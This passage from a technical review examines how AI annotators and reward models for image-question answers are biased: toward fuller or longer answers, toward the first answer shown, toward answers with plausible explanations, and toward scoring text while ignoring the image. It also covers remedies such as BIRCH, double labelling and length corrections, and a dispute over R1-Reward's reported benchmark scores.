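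These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' diagnosis. In a text-only pair about a proof or a piece of advice, the text contains everything needed to decide which answer is better. A model that learns to follow an argument from such pairs can use that skill on a question with an image. In POVID, the text also predicts the label, but through traces of how GPT-4V inserted the errors, and learning to recognize those traces is of no use elsewhere.

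However, reweighting may discard some useful training along with the shortcuts, because the text-only model cannot distinguish shortcuts from good reasons to prefer an answer. If an answer in VLFeedback wins because its reasoning is sound, and the text-only model detects this, the pair gets a low weight, just as it would if the model had detected GPT-4V's prose style. This loss might be hard to see in the experiments by Li and colleagues, because all three of their datasets deal largely with describing images and answering questions about them. It would matter more for mathematics or safety.

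Mixing in text-only pairs could make up for that loss. Such a pair has no image to remove, so the main model and the text-only model receive the same input and should have similar training losses. The pair's weight would then be about 0.5, which is higher than for an image pair whose preferred answer can be guessed from the text alone and lower than for one that needs its image. The formula could handle the mixture unchanged, but Li and colleagues trained only on pairs with images, so whether the two approaches work together is still untested.

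## AI annotators that favour the fuller answer over the image

AI annotators can also rely on the wording of an answer when they label preference data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks for the name of a park shown in a photograph. One answer says that the name is not visible, while the other gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred the first answer, but a vision-language model acting as judge chose the second. When asked the question directly, the same model replied that the photograph does not show the name.

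So the judge could read the photograph and still preferred the invented name. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates these cases from ones where the judge misreads the image. Better image recognition would reduce misreadings, but it may do little for a judge that can already answer the question correctly.

### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues gave several judges the same preference pairs twice, once with the image and once without it. They call the difference in accuracy the Image Reliance Score, or IRS:

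$$\text{IRS} = \text{Acc}(\text{with image}) - \text{Acc}(\text{without image})$$

The pairs came from VL-RewardBench and from MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark with 7,756 pairs of answers written by six vision-language models. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | MLLM-as-a-Judge, without image | IRS | IRS on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
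| GPT-4o | 66.45 | 65.46 | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 | 64.94 | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28 | 62.46 | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | −1.01 | 2.52 |

The IRS measures only the net effect of the images on accuracy, so these numbers don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images. If adding the images corrects 100 verdicts out of 1,000 and makes 90 others wrong, the IRS is 1 point, although the images changed 19% of the verdicts. A low IRS can also come from a benchmark whose items can mostly be judged without the images, since even a judge with perfect vision would gain little from them.

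Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, raise the same objection. They argue that in most benchmark pairs the answer that fits the image is also the more fluent one, so accuracy can't show whether a judge relied on the image or the wording. Their test starts with written reasoning that contains one false claim about a chart or picture, then edits the image to make that claim true, leaving the text unchanged. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. Their Verdict Grounding Score is the share of verdicts that change after this edit, minus the share that change when the image is re-encoded with the same content. A judge that ignores images scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

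GPT-4o averaged 0.43 on this test and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.46, so neither ignores the image entirely. In a companion test on the unedited images, GPT-4o scored the correct reasoning above the version with the false claim 65% of the time. A judge that ignored the image would do so at most 50% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, averaged 0.70 on the first test and 87% on the second. These averages give equal weight to four datasets, two of which have only 16 and 22 items, so small differences between judges mean little.

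A low score on the editing test doesn't prove that a model ignores the image either. On one of the small datasets, an 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision model always preferred the correct reasoning when given the original image, yet its Verdict Grounding Score was 0.00. Khanbayov and Kurban explain that a model's verdict cannot change in response to an edit the model doesn't detect. The two studies suggest that GPT-4o uses images, though unreliably, and that its 1-point IRS partly reflects the benchmark.

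### Informativeness bias

The IRS says nothing about what judges rely on instead of the image. Zou and colleagues' explanation is informativeness, by which they mean how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure it, they gave GPT-4o each question and both answers without the image and asked which answer was more informative, regardless of whether it was correct. They then split the pairs into those where people preferred the fuller answer and those where people preferred the other one. Informativeness bias, or IB, is the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two groups:

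$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}(\text{fuller answer preferred}) - \text{Acc}(\text{fuller answer not preferred})$$

They calculated length bias the same way, with the longer answer in place of the fuller one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge the results were:

| Judge | Accuracy, fuller answer preferred | Accuracy, fuller answer not preferred | Informativeness bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
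| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 26.3% on pairs where people rejected the fuller answer, which means that it picked the fuller answer in nearly three quarters of them. These pairs may be harder, since a judge often needs the image to see what is wrong with the fuller answer, but difficulty alone would lower accuracy only to 50%, the result of guessing.

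People preferred the fuller answer in 68% of all pairs, so a rule that always picked it would beat all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. When the researchers resampled the benchmark so that people preferred the fuller answer in only half the pairs, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%. For GPT-4o, this is the average of its scores on the two kinds of pair, 85.3% and 26.3%. The researchers consider the balanced figure closer to the judges' real performance. That depends on the data to be labelled, because GPT-4o would do about as well as its original score on a collection where fuller answers are usually better. The balanced figure is more useful for measuring how little these judges add to a simple preference for detail.

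The image reduces the bias somewhat. Without it, informativeness bias grew by up to 18.6 points, and the IRS was higher in the group where the fuller answer loses than in the other group, for every judge on both benchmarks.

Fuller answers are usually longer, but length explains less than half of the bias towards them. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without new information, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. The exact size of the remaining bias is less certain, because padding also makes an answer worse to read. A judge that penalises repetition would mark down the padded answer, which is usually the less informative one, and this would look like informativeness bias.

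### Human labels and GPT-4o's ratings

Zou and colleagues treat the human labels as unbiased, so people have an informativeness bias of zero by definition. Errors in the labels can therefore make a judge without this bias appear to have it.

Suppose the fuller answer is better in 75% of pairs, and the annotators mislabel 14% of all pairs at random. They would then mark the fuller answer as better in 68% of pairs, as on this benchmark. About a third of the remaining 32% would be mislabelled pairs in which the fuller answer was better. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with 95% of the labels in the first group and 67% in the second, which would give it an informativeness bias of 28 points.

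An error rate of 14% is realistic, because two people who each err independently at that rate would agree on 76% of pairs, which is how often people agreed in the check of VLFeedback's labels described earlier. Label noise could therefore explain a bias as large as Phi-4-multimodal's, but less than half of GPT-4o's 59 points.

The researchers corrected labels they found to be wrong before running their tests. This should reduce the noise, but the corrections require judgement. In one pair, the question is how many flags are visible, and the answers are "too many to count" and "27". The annotators preferred "27", but the researchers considered the vaguer answer better because the true number is clearly much higher. A correction like this moves a pair into the group where the fuller answer loses, so the researchers' view of what makes an answer good affects the size of the bias they measure.

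GPT-4o's ratings of informativeness agreed with people's in 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench. But the people and GPT-4o used the same broad criteria: helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. The prompt also lists conciseness, which conflicts with defining informativeness as going beyond a minimal reply. "More informative" in this study therefore means something close to "better, as far as one can tell from the text". Some preference for such answers is reasonable, but not when the image contradicts them.

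GPT-4o was also one of the study's judges, so it was tested on pairs that had been split using its own text-only judgments. This could exaggerate its measured bias, but it can't explain the results for other judges. LLaVA-1.6-34B had a slightly larger bias than GPT-4o, at 60.2 points.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose BIRCH, a judging procedure that requires no training. The judge first revises each of the two answers against the image, correcting errors and removing claims that the image does not support. It then merges the revisions into one reference text, the "anchor". Finally, it compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one. If an answer calls an aeroplane a Boeing 747 and the photograph isn't clear enough to tell, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" in the anchor and adds that the model cannot be confirmed.

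A simpler method is to have the judge write its own answer to the question and use that as the reference. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the fuller answer loses, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on pairs where the fuller answer wins, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge began rejecting true details because its own short answer did not mention them. An anchor built from the candidates avoids this because it keeps every detail that passes the check. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 45.3% where the fuller answer loses and 90.1% where it wins, and overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%.

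Across eight judges and two benchmarks, BIRCH improved accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. Gains were smallest for weaker models such as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which often cannot correct the answers, and for Phi-4-multimodal, which had less bias to begin with. The extra step roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 GPU.

Informativeness bias fell too, from 59.0 to 44.8 points for GPT-4o and from 52.9 to 35.9 for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. GPT-4o made fewer errors with BIRCH, but roughly 70% of them still favoured the fuller answer. In 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge, it originally made about 24 errors in favour of the fuller answer and 10 against it, compared with about 17 and 7 with BIRCH.

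The remaining errors can arise at either step. In one example, a chart gives a TikTok user 5,200 million likes, but one answer says 5.2 million. The anchor repeated the wrong figure, so GPT-4o chose the wrong answer. In another example, the question was what the balloon in the picture was filled with. The anchor was correct, but the judge still picked the more detailed answer, which never said what was in the balloon.

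### Black images, swapped images and redundant captions

*MM-JudgeBias* removes or replaces the evidence given to a judge and checks whether the score changes, rather than comparing judges with human labels. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10 with the original question and image, then scores the same answer with one or both of them altered. The benchmark has 1,804 samples drawn from 29 existing datasets and covers nine biases, with about 200 samples for each. The researchers tested 26 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning.

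Three of the nine tests show most directly whether a judge uses the image. One replaces the image with a black rectangle, and another replaces it with an unrelated image. The judge can then no longer confirm the answer, so it should give the answer a lower score. The third appends a detailed caption of the image to the question. The caption adds nothing the image did not already show, so the score should stay the same.

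If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the score after the change, the two metrics for one sample are

$$\text{BD} = \frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1}, \qquad \text{BC} = 1-\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{\max(y-1,\;10-y)}$$

Bias-Deviation (BD) applies where the score should fall, and measures the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. It excludes answers that initially scored 1. Bias-Conformity (BC) applies where the score should not move. For both metrics, higher is better. If an answer scores 9 with its image and 7 with a black one, BD is 2/8, or 0.25. If the caption raises the 9 to 10, BC is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. BC would also be 0.875 if the caption lowered the score to 8, so it does not show whether redundant text makes judges more generous.

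| Judge | Black image (BD) | Swapped image (BD) | Redundant caption (BC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.822 |
| Average of all models | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.856 |

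These BD values mean that an answer scoring 9 with its image would get about 1.7 from Gemini 3 Pro, 7.5 from GPT-5.1 and 8.3 from Qwen2.5-VL-72B with a black image. General ability does not explain the spread. GPT-5.1, with reasoning effort set to high, did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.291 with thinking. Models trained as judges did no better, with LLaVA-Critic-72B scoring 0.147 on the black-image test.

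The judges' written comments show how an answer can keep a high score even when the image is wrong. One task was to add figures from a 1970s financial report and compare the sum with the total budget. After the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants, the judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, then assessed whether the answer's arithmetic was consistent.

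The black-image test is less clear-cut than the swapped-image one, because a judge without an image might reasonably abstain and the standard prompt does not allow that. The researchers repeated the test with three judges and an option to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on 87% of samples when both the question and the image were missing, but on only 8.8% when only the image was missing. On the black-image samples it did score, its BD was 0.123, nearly the same as before, so the lack of an abstention option does not explain its low BD.

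Some samples may also need the image less than intended. In one, the question is whether the main building at a large logistics site is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer given is metal, because such buildings usually have it, and a judge can rate this as plausible without the photograph. Human reviewers were supposed to reject questions answerable without the image, but a few like this would lower every judge's BD. They would not explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which judged the same samples.

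Prompting can help. When GPT-5 mini was told to break the task down and inspect the question, image and answer separately, its BD rose from 0.111 to 0.372 on black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 on swapped images. However, it became worse at detecting mismatched questions, with BD falling from 0.995 to 0.852, and its scores became slightly less stable under changes that should not affect them.

### Confident tone and plausible explanations

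The invented park name is more detailed than the correct answer, sounds more certain, and supplies the name that the question asks for. Zou and colleagues' method does not separate the effects of these three advantages. No published study appears to have tested how a confident tone alone affects judges of answers about images.

The closest evidence comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation that came with the answer. The questions concern medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the 180 answers in the main set, of which 96 are wrong, and all the explanations. Fourteen judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then accepted or rejected each answer. Their average rejection rates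 were:

| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more lenient towards all answers, right or wrong. To separate leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong, the researchers use two quantities from signal detection theory. Let $R_w$ be the rejection rate for wrong answers, $R_c$ the rate for correct ones, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve:

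$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a greater tendency to accept. Based on the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' own calculation, done judge by judge, also shows a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

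Such a shift matters when only the wrong answer in a preference pair has a good explanation, and would do little harm if both answers had equally good ones. On these averages, judges accept 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong answers when neither has an explanation, a difference of 19 points. If only the wrong answers have a plain justification, judges accept 70.3% of them and the difference shrinks to 6 points.

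The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its forcefulness. Three language models rated how rhetorical each of the 41 persuasive techniques sounded, and the ratings did not correlate with how far rejection of wrong answers fell. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and information-dense arguments, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. Generic filler in the form of an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

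This counts against tone as the main cause, but a justification without rhetoric can still state a false claim with complete certainty. A direct test of confidence would keep an answer's content the same and vary only phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "very confidently". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used that design for judges of text-only answers, and it should work for questions about images with little change.

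Explanations also make some newer models more lenient. GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of wrong answers without an explanation and 27.1% with a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when those came with explanations; Gemini's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%. But on a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, explanations made Luna more lenient too. Cai and colleagues also found that being able to answer a question only partly protects a judge from this effect. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

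### Datasets labelled by such judges

The accuracies that Zou and colleagues report allow an estimate of how much a biased annotator skews a dataset. Suppose GPT-4o labels a collection in which the fuller answer is better in 68% of pairs, with the same accuracy on each type of pair as on MLLM-as-a-Judge. It would choose the fuller answer in 85.3% of those pairs and 73.7% of the others, or 82% of all pairs.

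A reward model that could detect only which answer is fuller would learn from correct labels to give that answer a bonus of $\ln(0.68/0.32)$, or 0.75 points. From GPT-4o's labels it would learn a bonus of $\ln(0.82/0.18)$, about 1.5 points, so the annotator's bias doubles the reward for detail. With BIRCH, GPT-4o would still choose the fuller answer in 79% of pairs. The labels would contain fewer errors, but a reward model trained on them would learn nearly the same preference for detail as without BIRCH. Zou and colleagues tested BIRCH only as a judge and did not train a reward model on its labels.

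Reweighting the pairs, as described for the three datasets above, should reduce the effect, because a text-only model can learn to predict these errors.

None of these studies tested GPT-4V, the annotator for VLFeedback, so the size of the problem in that dataset is hard to estimate. If GPT-4V's scores for faithfulness to the image depend mostly on the text, a fuller answer gains points for helpfulness and loses few for details that the image contradicts.

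The choice of annotator evidently matters a lot. The black-image and swapped-image tests are easy to run on a sample of the data before labelling starts. If an annotator's scores barely change under either test, it is probably scoring the text, and its labels for hallucination or visual detail are worth a human check.

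## The order of answers in labelling and in benchmark tests

Researchers test an AI annotator for position bias by showing it the same image, question and answers twice, once in each order. An annotator that judges only the content prefers the same answer both times.

A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped doesn't prove position bias, because annotators also contradict themselves when nothing has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, gave GPT-4V and Gemini the same comparisons six times. GPT-4V gave the same verdict in more than half of the repeats for only 67.5% of pairs, and Gemini did so for 54.7%.

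A better measure of position bias is $p_1 - p_2$, where $p_1$ is the annotator's accuracy when the better answer comes first and $p_2$ is its accuracy when the better answer comes second. An annotator with $p_1$ = 80% and $p_2$ = 60% has a position bias of 20 points towards the first answer. Random inconsistency lowers both accuracies, so it doesn't create a difference between them.

The black-image and swapped-image tests in *MM-JudgeBias* cannot detect position bias, because the judge scores one answer at a time. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found this bias in two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, which consistently favoured one position when comparing pairs. They also asked LLaVA to rank sets of answers. When the prompt contained the sequence "ABCD", LLaVA returned that order 88.2% of the time. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match it about 4% of the time.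 Adding several examples to the prompt reduced the copying.

### Position and length bias in 25 languages

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured position bias on a much larger scale with MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark of more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. Half of it is a translation of VL-RewardBench, the test by Li and colleagues. The other half consists of questions about charts, each with one answer from Gemini 1 Pro and one from Claude 3 Haiku. These questions had no human labels, so GPT-5 chose the better answer to each. In a sample of 300, at least two of three human reviewers agreed with its choice 93.5% of the time.

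The team tested 22 judges, all released before 2026, and showed them every pair in its original order and in reverse. They report accuracy averaged over the two orders, and the difference between the orders as position bias. These are results for some of the open models, in per cent and percentage points:

| Judge | Accuracy, translated VL-RewardBench | Position bias, translated VL-RewardBench | Position bias, charts |
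|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9 | 36.4 | 0.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 53.6 | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.7 | 40.6 | 3.5 |

The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models have almost the same accuracy, but the smaller model scores about 80% in one answer order and 44% in the other. The larger model scores between 61% and 64% in both. Among the closed models with more than 70% accuracy, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest position bias and Grok-4.1-Fast had a very large one.

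The low figures for charts may not mean that judges are less sensitive to order there. If $s$ is the share of pairs in which the better answer came first in the original order, and a judge is equally biased on all pairs, then

$$\text{Acc}(\text{original}) - \text{Acc}(\text{reversed}) = (2s-1)(p_1-p_2)$$

When $s$ is one half, the difference is zero even for a judge that always picks the first answer. Laskar and colleagues do not report $s$, but the 55.9-point difference for InternVL-3.5-2B is possible only if the better answer had the same position in at least 78% of the translated VL-RewardBench pairs. The chart pairs could be much closer to balanced. For example, if Gemini's answer always came first and GPT-5 preferred each system about equally often, every judge would appear nearly unbiased on those pairs.

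Comparisons between languages avoid this problem, since the pairs and their original order are the same in each language. Average position bias was lower in English than in the other languages, at 5.1 versus 10.0 points for the Gemma-3 models, 15.8 versus 31.2 for InternVL-3.5, and 11.0 versus 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. Judges may rely more on position when the content is harder for them to compare.

The length results are harder to interpret. Laskar and colleagues define length bias as a preference for an answer that is longer but wrong, and report 34% to 43% for the open models on the translated VL-RewardBench and 50% to 71% on charts. These figures are probably the share of a judge's errors that favour the longer answer. They can't be shares of all pairs, because Qwen3-VL-32B has a length bias of 39% but errs on only 31% of pairs. If they are shares of errors, a judge that ignored length would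 still score above zero, and its score would depend on how often the longer answer is the worse one.

In an older, clearer test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 lengthen answers without changing their meaning. Average scores on a five-point scale rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and by 0.75 with Gemini.

### What reward models learn from a biased annotator

An annotator's position bias reaches a discriminative reward model only through the labels. Suppose the annotator, who is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second, labels answers from two equally good systems, A and B. If A's answer always comes first, the annotator picks it in 80% of the pairs where it is better and 40% where it is worse, or 60% overall. A reward model that can tell only which system wrote an answer then learns a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 points, for A's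 style. If the order is random, neither system gains. The labels are 70% correct, and a reward model that can recognise the better answer learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 points. The labelling errors make the model less confident but don't reverse its ranking.

A generative reward model with both answers in its prompt can have a position bias of its own. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model with reinforcement learning. It reasons about the two answers, then outputs "1" or "2", and receives a reward during training for matching the label. The team shuffled its 200,000 pairs so that "1" and "2" were correct equally often.

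Without this balance, the model could earn extra reward by favouring the more common number. But a preference it already had for the first answer could survive on the hardest pairs, because balancing doesn't penalise it there. When the model can't judge a pair, always answering "1" earns the reward half the time, as often as guessing.

### Shuffling, double labelling, votes and separate scores

Shuffling is the cheapest remedy for labelling, since it needs only one verdict per pair, but it leaves just as many wrong labels.

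A second method is to ask for a verdict in each order and keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree. With the same annotator, and assuming that the verdicts are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The two verdicts differ on the other 44%, which are discarded. Of the remaining labels, 48 out of 56, or about 86%, are correct.

In practice, the two verdicts on a pair aren't independent, because the annotator sees the same image and answers both times. If it miscounts the mugs in a photograph, it will probably miscount them again after the swap. For example, an annotator might be right in both orders on 60% of pairs, wrong in both on 20%, and pick whichever answer comes first on the other 20%. Its accuracy would again be 80% when the better answer comes first and 60% when it comes second. Double labelling would then discard only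 20% of pairs, and 75% of the remaining labels would be correct.

| Method | Verdicts per pair | Pairs kept | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, random order | 1 | 100% | 70% |
| Agreement in both orders, independent errors | 2 | 56% | 86% |
| Agreement in both orders, repeated errors | 2 | 80% | 75% |
| Majority of five in one random order, independent errors | 5 | 100% | 81% |

A high rate of agreement is therefore not a sign of accurate labels. If $a$ is the annotator's accuracy averaged over both orders and $d$ the share of pairs discarded, the share of correct labels among those kept is

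$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2a-1}{2(1-d)}$$

The double labelling gives $d$, and a small sample with reliable human labels is enough to estimate $a$. For a given $a$, the labels are better when more pairs are discarded.

Each discarded pair received one right and one wrong verdict, so a single verdict in random order would have been right only half the time. Discarding these pairs removes noise, but it probably also removes many close comparisons, such as those between two good descriptions that differ in one small detail of the image. Zhang and colleagues argue in *DT2IT-MRM* that a dataset made up mostly of clear-cut preferences requires more examples and tends to cause overfitting.

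The filter does not remove errors whose cause is unrelated to the order of the answers. An annotator that favours fuller answers will choose the answer with the invented third mug in either order, so the wrong label will look reliable. In the example with repeated errors, a single verdict in random order gives 30 wrong labels per 100 pairs, 10 of them due to position. Double labelling removes those 10 and keeps the other 20, which have other causes.

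R1-Reward selected pairs for reinforcement learning in nearly the opposite way. It kept pairs on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the existing label, or failed three times. This keeps difficult comparisons in the training data, but pairs with wrong labels are also likely to be kept, because a good judge will disagree with those labels.

Majority voting reduces random errors, but repeated votes in the same order do not cancel position bias. With five independent votes, the annotator's accuracy would rise from 80% to 94% when the better answer comes first and from 60% to 68% when it comes second. The average improves, but the position bias grows from 20 points to 26. If accuracy with the better answer second started below 50%, voting would lower it further. The votes have to be split between the two orders. *DT2IT-MRM* does this when relabelling data by having several models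 each vote once per order.

Scoring each answer in a separate prompt removes the order, but the annotator can no longer compare the answers directly. Human reviewers in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with 79.3% of GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs but only 69.9% of its separate scores. The figures for Gemini were 72.4% and 67.7%. The tasks differ, since a reviewer can agree that one answer is better without agreeing that it deserves a score of 4, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much worse separate scoring is.

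Separate scores also produce ties. Gemini gave most answers about 4 out of 5, so its scores do little to show which of two answers is better. Other biases remain, as longer answers gained their 0.6 and 0.75 points when scored separately. *DT2IT-MRM* combines the two approaches by keeping only pairs on which joint and separate scores agree.

### The dispute over R1-Reward's test scores

Answer order matters in benchmark tests as well. If the better answer always comes first, a judge that always outputs "1" scores 100%.

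According to *DT2IT-MRM*, R1-Reward was evaluated with this fixed order. Zhang, Lu and colleagues had reported that their model scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. In the tests run for *DT2IT-MRM*, the released model scored 50.8% and 53.0%, close to guessing. The R1-Reward paper describes how the training pairs were balanced but does not give the order used in its tests.

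The critics allege a second fault. They found that the model often repeated itself in long loops, and that the evaluation code failed to extract a verdict from many of its outputs. They don't report how many outputs failed or test the two faults separately.

Either fault could account for the whole difference on VL-RewardBench. Suppose the model's accuracy is 71.9% with the better answer first, and the critics put that answer first half the time. Accuracy would then have to be about 30% with the better answer second to give an average of 50.8%, which is a position bias of 42 points. Pixtral-12B's measured bias is nearly as large, at 40.6 points.

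Alternatively, the model could have no position bias and be right in 71.9% of its readable verdicts. If 29% of its verdicts were unreadable and counted as errors, its score would fall to 50.8%. Other judges have similar failure rates. In Laskar and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically for judging, followed the required output format only 69.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 49.5% with unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, but it may have been right in about 71% of the readable ones.

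The critics' coding results suggest that failure to extract verdicts had at least some effect. R1-Reward scored 27.5% on coding in their run, against 79.6% in the original paper. If the answer order was random, position bias alone would not normally push a judge that far below 50%, but counting many missing verdicts as errors would.

The original figures are also inconsistent with each other. R1-Reward's reported accuracies on VL-RewardBench are 63.8% on general requests, 85.7% on hallucination and 64.8% on reasoning. Weighted by the number of pairs in each category, they average 77.2%, but the reported overall accuracy is 71.9%. The critics raise the same kind of objection to *BaseReward*, which has the same lead author. Its category scores average 86.1%, but its reported overall accuracy is 82.2%. These mismatches don't show which numbers are wrong.

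The critics are also competitors, since their paper presents a rival reward model that outperforms R1-Reward and other models. Their test procedure does not appear to fail for every generative model that reasons before giving a verdict, since they measured 73.0% on VL-RewardBench for another such model, UnifiedReward-Think. R1-Reward's developers do not appear to have published a reply, and no independent team appears to have rerun the test. Because R1-Reward is public, a third team could settle most of the question by testing it with the answers in both orders and counting unreadable verdicts separately.

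The dispute is about the model's test scores and gives less reason to doubt its training data. The discriminative model trained on that data in the *BaseReward* experiments did well. It scored each answer separately, so a fixed answer order could not have raised its result.

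## Length corrections, and what happens when they go too far

People often want detail, so a reward model that favours longer answers is not necessarily wrong. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) note that people usually rate a thorough summary or explanation above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for a long answer. They leave open whether length and human preference are uncorrelated.

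Removing the whole correlation between length and reward goes too far when some of it reflects real differences in quality. Suppose better answers tend to contain more, so that quality and length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.3 across a dataset. If a correction subtracts $b$ times the length from a perfect quality score, the result is uncorrelated with length only when $b = 0.3$. The longer of two equally good answers one standard deviation apart in length then scores 0.3 lower. A safer aim is that extra words don't raise the reward when the content stays the same.

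Most controlled experiments on length, including all those described below, use text-only reward models. The corrections should also work on image tasks, because discriminative multimodal models learn from the same loss and can acquire the same kind of length bonus. The measured effect sizes don't carry over, because each detail added to an answer about a photograph is another claim that may not match the photograph, and a text-only experiment can't show whether a reward model checks it. Even the direction of the length effect may differ, since the longer answer is usually preferred in RLHF-V and usually rejected in POVID.

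### Padded answers and human preferences

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how people and reward models respond to extra length. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It then rewrote each answer to make it longer, with instructions to change nothing else, and rewrote the longer version to make it shorter again. The test compares the two rewrites, rather than the original and the longer version, so any polish or clumsiness that GPT-4o adds in rewriting should affect both equally.

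Three people judged each pair. Leaving out ties, the majority preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored it higher in 60.1% of pairs on average. The human rate is a better target than 50% because people usually dislike padding but sometimes want the longer text. The rewriting does not isolate length perfectly. In the team's sample, the lengthened answer about the benefits of exercise adds mentions of jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day.

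As a remedy, the team had GPT-4o worsen the rejected answers in existing training pairs by lengthening them, adding jargon or making them vaguer. Joint training on 500 pairs of each kind reduced the preference for the longer version from 60.1% to 45.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark for text reward models, fell by about 0.9%.

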